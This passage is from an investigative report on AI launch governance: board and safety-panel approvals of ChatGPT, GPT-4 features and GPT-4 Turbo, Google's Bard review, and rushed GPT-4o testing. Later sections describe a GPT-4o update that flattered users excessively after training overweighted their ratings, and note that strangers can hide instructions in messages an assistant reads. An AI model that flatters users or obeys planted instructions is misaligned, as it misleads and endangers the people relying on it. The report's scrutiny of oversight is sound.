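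Later rules are clearer about the board's powers. Zeff's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* reports that guidelines issued after Altman's dismissal let the board overrule him on any decision. The directors arguably had that power all along, under the words "subject to control of the Board", but they could not overrule a decision they had not heard about. OpenAI restructured in 2025, and its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the new for-profit corporation under the nonprofit's control and oversight. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the original plan, says the result gives the nonprofit approval rights over safety decisions, including a power to halt a model's release. By September 2026 the group was writing that the board's Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has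 such a right. Nobody has produced an equivalent written power from 2022, and it would be a mistake to judge ChatGPT's release by powers that the board obtained in writing years later.

### Did a safety panel review it?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) probably already existed when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. There appears to be no public account of whether it reviewed ChatGPT or GPT-3.5, the model behind it, and nobody seems to have accused OpenAI of skipping that review.

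OpenAI may not have needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to release ChatGPT. ChatGPT launched on GPT-3.5, which was a good deal weaker than GPT-4. If OpenAI and Microsoft had set the capability thresholds for DSB review with GPT-4 in mind, GPT-3.5 would have fallen below them.

If GPT-3.5 did reach a threshold, the DSB ought to have reviewed a model of that generation by March 2022, when developers could start building on one. But approval of a text model for software developers would not obviously cover ChatGPT, which ran on a version trained further for conversation and was free to anyone who signed up. A reviewer might worry about different things in a chatbot for the general public, such as what it tells a lonely teenager.

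OpenAI may have reviewed ChatGPT through a less formal process, and even a proper review might have left few written records. Toner said in her deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies that they were fairly slapdash at first.

### OpenAI's side

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and The Atlantic reported that people inside the company called it a "low-key" one. OpenAI also announced it quietly, introducing the chatbot as a model that "interacts in a conversational way", according to the South China Morning Post. If staff thought they were adding a chat window to technology that developers already had, they may not have considered it worth the directors' time. ChatGPT became what Zilis called a "massive" launch only over the following weeks.

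This is a reasonable answer to a charge of recklessness, but a less convincing excuse for not telling the directors about the release. Toner testified that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and that between then and April 2023 it had several conversations, some of them detailed, about conflicts of interest. So the directors had already seen a stronger model and were talking to management during these months, but management did not tell them that OpenAI was about to release a weaker model to the public, which it could have done by email.

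Microsoft's leaders may have had a better idea of what was coming. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was working on a book in 2023, and a draft chapter became an exhibit in the lawsuit. The passage Heath quotes describes a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022, where Altman demonstrated "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4". The name was probably applied in hindsight, and the ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in November did not run on GPT-4. But if the draft is roughly right, OpenAI was planning a chat product that summer and had shown it to its biggest investor. That makes it harder to believe the November launch was too trivial to mention to the board.

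OpenAI's formal reply relies on an investigation of Altman's dismissal by the law firm WilmerHale, which the company hired after his return. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed about 30,000 documents, and OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the announcement attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" but did not explain what caused it. Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, said the directors had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

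When Toner gave her interview two months later, Taylor said the company was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He also said the review had ruled out several possible reasons for the dismissal. According to him, the old board had not been worried about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners (Fortune, 2024).

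None of this contradicts Toner. She said management had not told the board about ChatGPT, and Taylor replied with a finding about why the board dismissed Altman a year later. Even on the dismissal, the two accounts are fairly compatible, because she complained about honesty and oversight and did not claim that ChatGPT was dangerous. Taylor's list of reasons ruled out for the dismissal includes what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners, but omits the most relevant item, what Altman told his own directors. WilmerHale's interviewers may well have asked about ChatGPT, and the full report would show what answers they got, but OpenAI has published only a summary. Zilis testified that the lack of a public explanation troubled her more than anything else about the episode.

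Altman had a chance to answer at the trial. Lopatto and Field (2026) report in the same live blog that he said "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, and that the directors who dismissed him would say only that he had not been consistently candid. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so." These answers don't address ChatGPT. There may have been a misunderstanding, for instance if he assumed that Brockman had told the others, but no one can assess that explanation unless he gives it.

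The old board can also be faulted for not letting Altman or Brockman tell their side before the dismissal. Toner acknowledged this in her deposition, as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported elsewhere in the blog. The directors may already have heard Altman's explanation for the ChatGPT launch, since Toner complained in 2024 that he always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" ready, but what he said about this launch is unknown.

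### A bypass, or a board left in the dark?

The launch counts as a bypass only if a rule in force on 30 November 2022 required a decision that nobody made. The directors' statements suggest that there was no such rule. Toner, Zilis and McCauley complain that nobody told them about the launch, but none of them has claimed publicly that the board had a right to approve it. A breach of such a right would have been the simplest ground for dismissing Altman, because it would have been much easier to prove than a general lack of candour. Toner's remark that she was used to being uninformed also suggests that the board was not routinely told about launches in advance.

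That same remark is the best evidence that the board could not do its job. Directors depend on the officers for most of what they know. OpenAI's 2017 bylaws gave every director a right to examine the company's books and records, and let any two directors call a special meeting. These powers are useful to a director who already suspects something, but she has to know about a launch before she can ask for its papers, as Toner later did for some GPT-4 features.

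If the board had been told on 23 November about a free demonstration of a model already available to developers, it would very likely have let the release go ahead. Perhaps someone would have asked which safety panel had reviewed it, or whether a public chatbot would push competitors to rush out their own, and the answers might have satisfied the directors. The failure to tell them about ChatGPT matters more because it was one of two such cases close together. GPT-4 was probably also answering users in India that autumn, and the directors did not learn about that from Altman either. One omission could be an oversight about a small project, but two gave the directors good reason to wonder what else they were missing.

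The clearest evidence against this reading would be a resolution or a clause in the for-profit's governing agreement that required the board's approval for new product releases, since management would then have broken it. A standing request from the directors for advance notice of launches would be less clear. Ignoring that request would be worse than forgetting to mention ChatGPT, but it would not bypass the board, because a request for information leaves the decision with management. If the DSB's thresholds covered GPT-3.5 and the panel never considered it, the launch bypassed the DSB regardless of what the directors knew.

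### The records that would settle it

OpenAI should hold nearly all of these records. The first is any list of decisions that needed board approval on the launch date, for both the nonprofit and its for-profit arm, along with any delegation that let the chief executive release products on his own authority. If such a delegation covered ChatGPT and did not require him to notify the board, the release did not need the board's approval.

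The board's agendas and minutes are the next records to check. The 2017 bylaws required the corporation's secretary to ensure a "full and complete record" of its proceedings. The minutes from autumn 2022 would show whether anyone mentioned a chatbot before the launch, perhaps in a passing line that the directors later forgot. The minutes of the later meeting that Zilis described could reveal more. They might record the directors telling Altman that he had broken a rule, or asking him to adopt one. A request for a new rule would be good evidence that none existed before.

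Formal meeting notices may not help much, because the 2017 bylaws required them to give only the date, place and time. Emails and briefing papers sent to the directors in November 2022 would be more useful. An unread message announcing the launch would considerably change the account of what the board was told.

The launch approval would name the model version, the person who made the decision and any safety review behind it. If it cites a DSB decision, the DSB's file would show whether that decision covered a public chatbot. The launch plan would probably include a forecast of how many people would sign up. If the board required notice only of important releases, that forecast could settle whether this release qualified, because the "low-key" defence would be credible if OpenAI had planned for a few thousand users but not if it had planned for a million.

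## Were GPT-4's features and GPT-4 Turbo approved as claimed?

GPT-4's features were probably not all approved as claimed. In late 2022 Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three of them, when it had approved only one. There is no public evidence that OpenAI launched the other two without approval.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, has testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal department had found GPT-4 Turbo exempt from DSB review. She also testified that she made sure it was reviewed anyway. If she is right, the launch did not bypass review, although Elon Musk's lawyer argued that it did.

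### Three features and one approval

The board meeting reportedly took place in December 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises Keach Hagey's account, reports that Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker add that Toner asked for the documents, and that the unapproved features included one that let customers fine-tune the model and another that used it as a personal assistant.

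The two accounts are consistent, since if two of the three features were unapproved, one was approved. But Toner may be the original source for both, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The scope of an approval matters for both features. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's examples. An insurance company might upload several thousand old claims with its staff's replies so that the model learns to answer the same way. This changes the model itself and can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests, sometimes without the customer meaning to. Reviewers who tested GPT-4 before its release would not have tested any of these altered versions. To approve fine-tuning, they would need to know whether OpenAI checks customers' examples and tests the resulting models.

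A personal assistant can use the same model that the reviewers tested, but it acts on the user's behalf. A user can delete a foolish email drafted by a chatbot, but an assistant with access to the user's account may send the email before the user can stop it. The assistant also reads messages from strangers, who can hide instructions in them.

So the DSB could have approved GPT-4 and still had good reason to hold back both features. This suggests an innocent explanation for what Altman told the board. He may have heard that GPT-4 had passed and assumed that its features had too. Or the panel may have agreed to the features subject to more work, and he may have left out that condition. Toner's remark that the DSB's methods were at first rather slapdash makes such a mix-up easier to believe.

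A list of complaints about Altman's management, which Murati wrote on 30 September 2022 and apparently gave to him, also gives this explanation some support. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), she wrote that Altman often told her a project was failing while admitting that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to come to her for information when he was unsure. She was not writing about safety approvals, but a chief executive who works like this could easily tell his board something he had not checked.

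Toner's view is harsher. She testified that the directors worried Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. His statement about the features would fit that description if he knew what the DSB had decided, but nobody has published evidence that he did. It is still fair to blame him for not checking, since Toner settled the question by reading documents and he or whoever briefed him could presumably have done the same.

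### Did the unapproved features launch anyway?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about three months after the meeting. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman called the model "still flawed, still limited" that day. Between the meeting and the release, the DSB could have approved the other features, or OpenAI could have left them out.

OpenAI did leave out fine-tuning. It did not offer GPT-4 fine-tuning to selected developers until November 2023, which gave the DSB almost a year to consider it. Customers might have had private access earlier, but nobody has reported this.

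The personal assistant is harder to trace because the published description is vague. Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI began a limited trial of plugins, which let ChatGPT search the web and use other companies' services, such as restaurant booking. If that was the feature the directors had discussed, the DSB needed to approve it by 23 March. But it may equally have been a feature that OpenAI dropped or released much later under another name.

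In both published accounts, the complaint is that Altman misinformed the board, not that OpenAI launched the features without approval. On present evidence, only his statement was wrong. GPT-4 was already being tested in India through Bing when he made it, but nobody has suggested that the test included either feature.

A wrong statement can still do harm, because directors who believe a panel has approved something will stop asking about it. How much harm this one did depends on when Toner saw the documents, which is not public. If she saw them in January, the directors had two months to insist on a proper decision before GPT-4 came out. If she saw them in April, they had already let the release go ahead, relying on approvals that did not exist.

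### What Murati says Altman told her

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents. Ten days later, according to Field, four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman.

The jury watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

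Her reason was a conversation with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel. She testified that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and called the difference a "misalignment".

Peters doesn't name the model. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, the allegation had already featured heavily in The New Yorker's article about Altman, which identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Ilya Sutskever's deposition supports this, because OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called the same dispute between Altman, Murati and Kwon "the Turbo matter" when she asked him about it.

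Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman and Kwon told her different things, but weaker evidence that Altman lied. Another lawyer in the legal department may have told Altman that the model was exempt. Or Kwon may have said something cautious, such as that a review might not be strictly necessary, which Altman then reported as a firm answer. Kwon could probably clear this up, but he does not seem to have given a public account.

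A general counsel would normally know if his department had exempted the company's most important new model, which weakens the innocent explanations. Murati also did not treat the conversation as an isolated incident. Khaleej Times reports that she was concerned Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite".

Murati has reasons to be unfair to Altman. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and she helped build the case against him in 2023. But she also wanted him to stay as chief executive, and her signature came first on the employees' letter demanding his return. Nor did she exaggerate the charge. She said her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her in a very hard job.

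That restraint makes her a more believable witness, but it limits what her testimony can prove. Musk's lawyers were using it to argue that OpenAI had neglected safety. Murati was describing a boss who made her job harder, and in the published reports she doesn't say that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. She may be separating management from safety too sharply, since a manager who misreports whether a model needs a safety review creates a safety problem, intentionally or not.

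### Did GPT-4 Turbo go through the DSB?

GPT-4 Turbo probably did go through the board. Peters reports Murati's testimony that she made sure of this to be safe. She was senior enough to arrange it, and she was testifying under oath. If the model had never been reviewed, saying so would have made her account of Altman more damaging.

The main uncertainty is when the review took place, because Peters paraphrases this part of her answer and gives no date. If the DSB finished after 6 November, OpenAI launched the model before it had the required decision, which would be a bypass. The phrase "to be safe" suggests that the review came first, because the precaution would have been less useful after the launch.

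The next day, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different version. According to Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. The claim about the false statement matches Murati's testimony, but the claim that the model was released without review contradicts it. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* describes Molo as working from a list of actions that witnesses had already described, yet no witness in the published accounts describes an unreviewed release of GPT-4 Turbo. Perhaps Molo had a document that the reporters did not see, or the reporter shortened his question. Unless such a document turns up, Murati's account is the better one.

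Both accounts might also be true if the review did not cover the whole launch. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo as a preview and offered a version that could read images as well as text. The DSB might have reviewed one version and not the other, or OpenAI might have given a few customers access before the review was finished. There is no evidence that either happened, but in both cases "it went through the board" would be true even though part of the launch was unapproved.

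Other reports have confused the story further. According to Business Insider, Tasha McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". That seems to combine this dispute with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 a year earlier, and Slashdot's summary of McCauley's testimony doesn't mention India. The Decoder, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman gave incorrect information to the board around the GPT-4 Turbo launch, but Murati testified that he gave it to her. The difference matters because misleading the directors would have damaged their oversight directly. No public first-hand account describes Altman telling the directors that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt.

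McCauley was not part of the conversation between Altman and Murati. She testified that Sutskever had emailed her dozens of pages of examples of Altman's behaviour, so she probably learned of the dispute from him.

### What Sutskever knew

Sutskever said in his deposition that he wrote those pages after talking to the independent directors, one of whom, most likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the finished memo only to the independent directors, using a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions to remove him, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". By then Sutskever had already concluded that the board should dismiss Altman, and he wrote the memo to argue for that rather than to investigate whether each charge was true.

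Sutskever's section on GPT-4 Turbo is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". This charge is narrower than Molo's because it concerns what Altman said about Kwon's opinion. The heading does not mention a launch without review, and Sutskever did not know whether there had been one.

Sutskever could not add anything about Kwon either, and couldn't remember Kwon's job title at the time. Eddy asked whether the discussions with Altman had really disturbed Kwon. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," Sutskever said. Later she asked why he had not spoken to people named in the memo, and he said it had not occurred to him.

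He admitted that he had not really known Altman's position on the review. Eddy then asked him whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is "for matters like this". He admitted that he could not vouch for the charge himself, but he did not retract it by saying that Murati had misled him or that Altman had told the truth. The charge is therefore about as strong as Murati's testimony and whatever her screenshots show.

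Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, so he was well placed to ask Kwon what he had said, or to ask whether the DSB had reviewed the model. The directors who received the memo could also have asked. In it, Sutskever suggested people for them to talk to, but he didn't know whether they had. He said the process that led to the dismissal was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

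In the directors' defence, they were not relying only on Sutskever. Toner had already read the documents on GPT-4's features and found that Altman's account of the DSB's decisions was wrong, so a report that he had also misquoted the company's lawyer must have seemed quite likely to be true. According to Fortune (2024), she told an interviewer in 2024 that the four directors who fired him had reached the point where "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Their distrust was reasonable, but it did not justify skipping a phone call to Kwon.

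### Could the model have been exempt?

GPT-4 Turbo arguably did not need a review. The DSB reviewed models that reached a capability threshold, and it had already reviewed GPT-4. If Turbo was mainly a cheaper way to provide similar abilities, the panel might have learned little from a second review. Developers also release minor updates often, and a panel that had to approve every one would soon be unable to review them carefully.

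On the other hand, Microsoft described the rule as requiring a review before a model's "first release", and OpenAI was presenting GPT-4 Turbo as a new model. Turbo could work with far more text at once, so people could use it for tasks GPT-4 could not handle. The panel's job also included finding out what a model could do, so checking a claim that Turbo was no more capable than GPT-4 in any way that mattered was part of its purpose.

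It is also unclear whether OpenAI's lawyers had the authority to exempt the model, even if one did tell Altman that it was exempt. They could advise on what the rule meant, but the DSB was shared with Microsoft, and one company's legal department could hardly release both companies from a joint agreement. Neither company has described a procedure for exemptions or said whether Microsoft would have had to agree to one.

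A review system can easily fail at legal exemptions, because few people ask to see the legal advice. Companies keep that advice confidential, and staff get used to hearing it second-hand. Murati could ask the general counsel directly, but an engineer who heard from the chief executive that legal had cleared a model would probably have gone ahead with the launch.

OpenAI deserves credit that its chief technology officer checked, and that the model apparently went to the DSB as a result. But the safeguard in this case depended on one executive's suspicion of her boss. Challenging Altman could also be unpleasant. The Decoder reports that when Murati raised problems with him directly, he brought human resources staff to their one-on-one meetings for several weeks.

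### Altman's denials and Schizer's opinion

Altman has denied being dishonest, but only in general terms. Musk's lawyers confronted him at the trial with criticism from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He testified that he believed he was trustworthy and described his troubles with the old board as misunderstandings. When The Verge asked why he thought the directors had lost trust in him, he said that would be a better question for them. He doesn't seem to have explained publicly which lawyer told him that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, or what he meant when he told the directors that the features had been approved.

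OpenAI can point to the WilmerHale investigation, after which the new board expressed its full confidence in Altman. OpenAI said in its announcement that the firm had "evaluated various corporate actions". WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, very likely read his memo, and may know exactly what Kwon told Altman. But the public summary does not cover DSB approvals, so people outside the company cannot use it to settle the dispute.

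Of the witnesses, David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit organisations, most directly addressed why this would matter even if GPT-4 Turbo was safe. Assuming Molo's version was true, he said, a board could not accept such conduct because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes him as saying, "What matters is the process issue."

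Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. Microsoft's lawyer attacked him for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he did not need to know about AI to judge what a nonprofit's board is responsible for. He was right, and his fee does not make his reasoning worse, but half of what he was told to assume is probably false.

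Suppose that Altman misreported the lawyers' advice but Murati sent the model to the DSB anyway. The model would have been reviewed, but the chief executive would still have given a senior colleague a false reason to skip the review. Schizer's argument does not depend on whether the model did any harm, so it should apply here too, though less strongly. A board would first need to know whether Altman had made an honest mistake. If he had, it could reasonably tell him to get legal advice in writing in future. If he had invented the exemption, it would be hard to justify keeping him in charge of a company whose safety rules depended on people telling the truth about them.

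Schizer also said that failing to give a board complete and reliable information was unacceptable. That criticism fits the GPT-4 features better than GPT-4 Turbo, because Altman was reportedly speaking to the directors themselves about the features.

### The records that would settle each episode

For GPT-4's features, the most useful record would be a separate DSB decision on each one. An entry that says only "GPT-4 approved" would not settle whether the DSB approved each feature. The decision on fine-tuning, for example, should give the model version, which customers could use the feature, what checks OpenAI would run on their examples, and any conditions. Its date could then be compared with the date of the board meeting, to test Altman's statement, and with the day the first customer got access, to see whether approval came before launch. The minutes of the December meeting would help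 to show what he said, because "the panel has approved these" and "the panel is fine with these in principle" are easy to confuse in memory three years later.

The papers Toner received must have contained part of this. They should also show when she asked for them, and therefore whether the directors learned of the missing approvals before GPT-4 came out.

The DSB's decision on GPT-4 Turbo would show whether Murati's account or Molo's is right, as long as it is dated and specifies which versions the panel reviewed, including whether the version that read images was among them.

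If OpenAI treated the model as exempt, there should be a written exemption that identifies the rule, explains why the model fell outside it, and is signed by someone with the authority to decide. For a joint board, that probably means someone from each company. The stated reasons could then be checked later. For example, a claim that Turbo was no more capable than GPT-4 could be compared with the test results.

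The lawyer's written advice would show whether Altman reported it correctly. If the advice was that the model was exempt, that would largely clear him, even if Kwon disagreed with the lawyer. If the advice was that a review was required, Altman would need to explain why he said otherwise. If there is no written advice, the best evidence would be the messages between Murati and Kwon. Some of these may be among the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, which the lawyers in Musk's case already have as Exhibit 19.

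OpenAI could refuse to show the legal advice to an outsider, because communications between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged. But it could prove that the advice existed without revealing the reasoning. A note made at the time, with the lawyer's name, the date and a one-line conclusion, would have been enough for Murati to check what Altman told her.

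## Is a hurried or overruled review the same as no review?

A hurried or overruled review is not the same as no review, though some bad reviews come close. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023 after a manager reportedly altered an assessment by staff who wanted to stop the launch. OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week before launching it in May 2024. In April 2025 it released an update to that model although some of its expert testers thought something was off. In all three cases employees assessed the model and someone senior decided to launch it, so on the public evidence none of these launches bypassed review.

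Launching over an objection is less bad than launching without hearing it, because an executive who hears the objection has at least made a decision, though perhaps a poor one. Google's senior leaders may never have heard the objection to Bard, in which case they hardly benefited from the review.

### Bard and the missing recommendation

Google had been slow to release chatbots, partly on purpose. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but thought it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report from April 2023. ChatGPT's success led Google to change course. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible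 Innovation group and attended the meeting, later recalled Walker's message to her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line," in a recording that the Times reviewed. Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

Gennai had to pass the new priorities on to her reviewers. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a December 2022 meeting where she suggested that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. She said child safety still had to reach 100 percent, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. A company that lowers a threshold before a review and tells its reviewers can be criticised for the new threshold, but it has not interfered with the review.

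The reported events of March are harder to defend. Two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard that recommended blocking its release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, which left less than three weeks to act on the reviewers' work.

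Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the analysis. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, because she had "escalated the resulting analysis" to senior leaders in product, research and business. They then decided on a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

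She doesn't deny in either reply that the reviewers advised against launching. In the first she nearly concedes it, since she would hardly need to explain that reviewers had no say unless they had tried to have one. She could also have added risks and still played them down by describing each one as milder. But she doesn't say whether the senior leaders saw the original evaluation, or knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If they knew, they knowingly overruled the reviewers, but if they saw only "the resulting analysis", they may have thought the reviewers were content.

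It is unclear whether any rule required the review. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary at Google, except for Google Cloud's products and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. But an unnamed former employee quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* said that Bard went through an "AI Principles Review", which sounds more formal, and that its experts said Google should not turn the system on. That source also accused Gennai of editing the responses, but may have been one of the people who had already spoken to the newspapers. If the review was voluntary, Google could have launched Bard without one and broken no rule.

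Bard also faced plenty of informal opposition inside Google. In employees' trials, Bard gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and answers about scuba diving that could have caused serious injury. In February, an employee called the chatbot "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. But other employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, so people inside the company could reasonably disagree with the reviewers.

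Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. If so, the objections affected the launch, though the reviewers had asked for something else. In its replies, the company defended its process and did not promise to change it.

### One week for GPT-4o

The dispute over GPT-4o is about the time allowed for its safety review. GPT-4o was the first major model OpenAI could review under its December 2023 framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides. OpenAI had promised to deploy its latest technology only if the company judged it safe in specific areas such as cybersecurity and nuclear threats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

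In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The Post's sources were three anonymous people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

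A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests took a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said the week was enough to complete them. Expecting the problem, he spoke in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, and they agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team also did practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

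The party is weak evidence, because companies have to plan launches before they finish testing, and they can cancel a party. The fallback plan is better evidence, and it favours OpenAI. With that plan, a bad result could have changed which model people got without cancelling the launch, which makes a bad result easier to report. But the plan also protected the launch date, and it would have helped only with a problem that the earlier version didn't share and that testers found within the week.

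A short test is limited because it is most likely to miss abilities that take effort to draw out. A team can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but to learn whether a model could help a determined person plan a cyberattack, testers need to try different instructions and tools and follow up on odd results. When they run out of time, the model tends to look less capable than it is. However, the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody has shown that a longer test would have changed the result.

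The Safety Advisory Group may have been worse off than the testers. The preparedness team warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, and nobody has said how much time it had. If the testing ran until just before the launch, the group might have had a day or two to study the scorecard and advise the company's leaders.

Two other complaints from the time are weaker evidence about the launch than they seem. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was judging the company as a whole. William Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had left in February, so he must have been talking about earlier products.

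OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time for the process in future. The preparedness team's representative said the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again." So the two sides agree on most of the facts, but nobody has said publicly which of OpenAI's leaders approved the launch, or whether the Safety Advisory Group advised them to wait.

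### The update that felt off

By the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed these updates. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. They also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch and mostly covered harms a malicious user might cause. Experienced model designers tried the model by hand, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

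*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how one ChatGPT update was tested. Engineers narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tried them on users. A version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

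OpenAI launched the model anyway. By its own account, the company had to choose between good test results and the "subjective flags" of its expert testers. It chose the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users excessively, and that night OpenAI changed its standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI found that it had probably given too much weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

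OpenAI has not said how long the testers had with HH or who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but that doesn't establish that he overruled anyone.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, or this kind of flattery, in its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. The accounts could both be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but wrote only that the tone was off in their formal feedback. If the channel was about HH and the people who made the decision were reading it, OpenAI's account understates the warning the company had. Good numbers can easily outweigh a comment that a model feels "slightly off", but a specific warning about flattery would have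 explained why the numbers were good.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some users were already talking to HH when Model Behavior gave its opinion. A limited test counts as a launch, as the one in India did, so this part of the review came after the launch had begun. OpenAI says it runs its safety checks before an A/B test, and it may not have required the vibe check by that point. It later promised to give hands-on testing more weight before making a model available to "any of our users".

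OpenAI changed its rules more clearly after this episode than either company did after the other two episodes. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised specific tests for sycophancy, which it had lacked. The new rules directly address what Willison (2025), writing on his technology blog, considered the biggest mistake, which was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

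*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a post by someone whose team used to build tests for AI misbehaviour, raises the question of what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. When OpenAI rolled back the update called HH, it restored a March version called GG, which was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but HH was fully available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of them. The review of GG may have mattered more than the review of HH, but almost nothing about it is public.

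### Launches that did not go ahead on schedule

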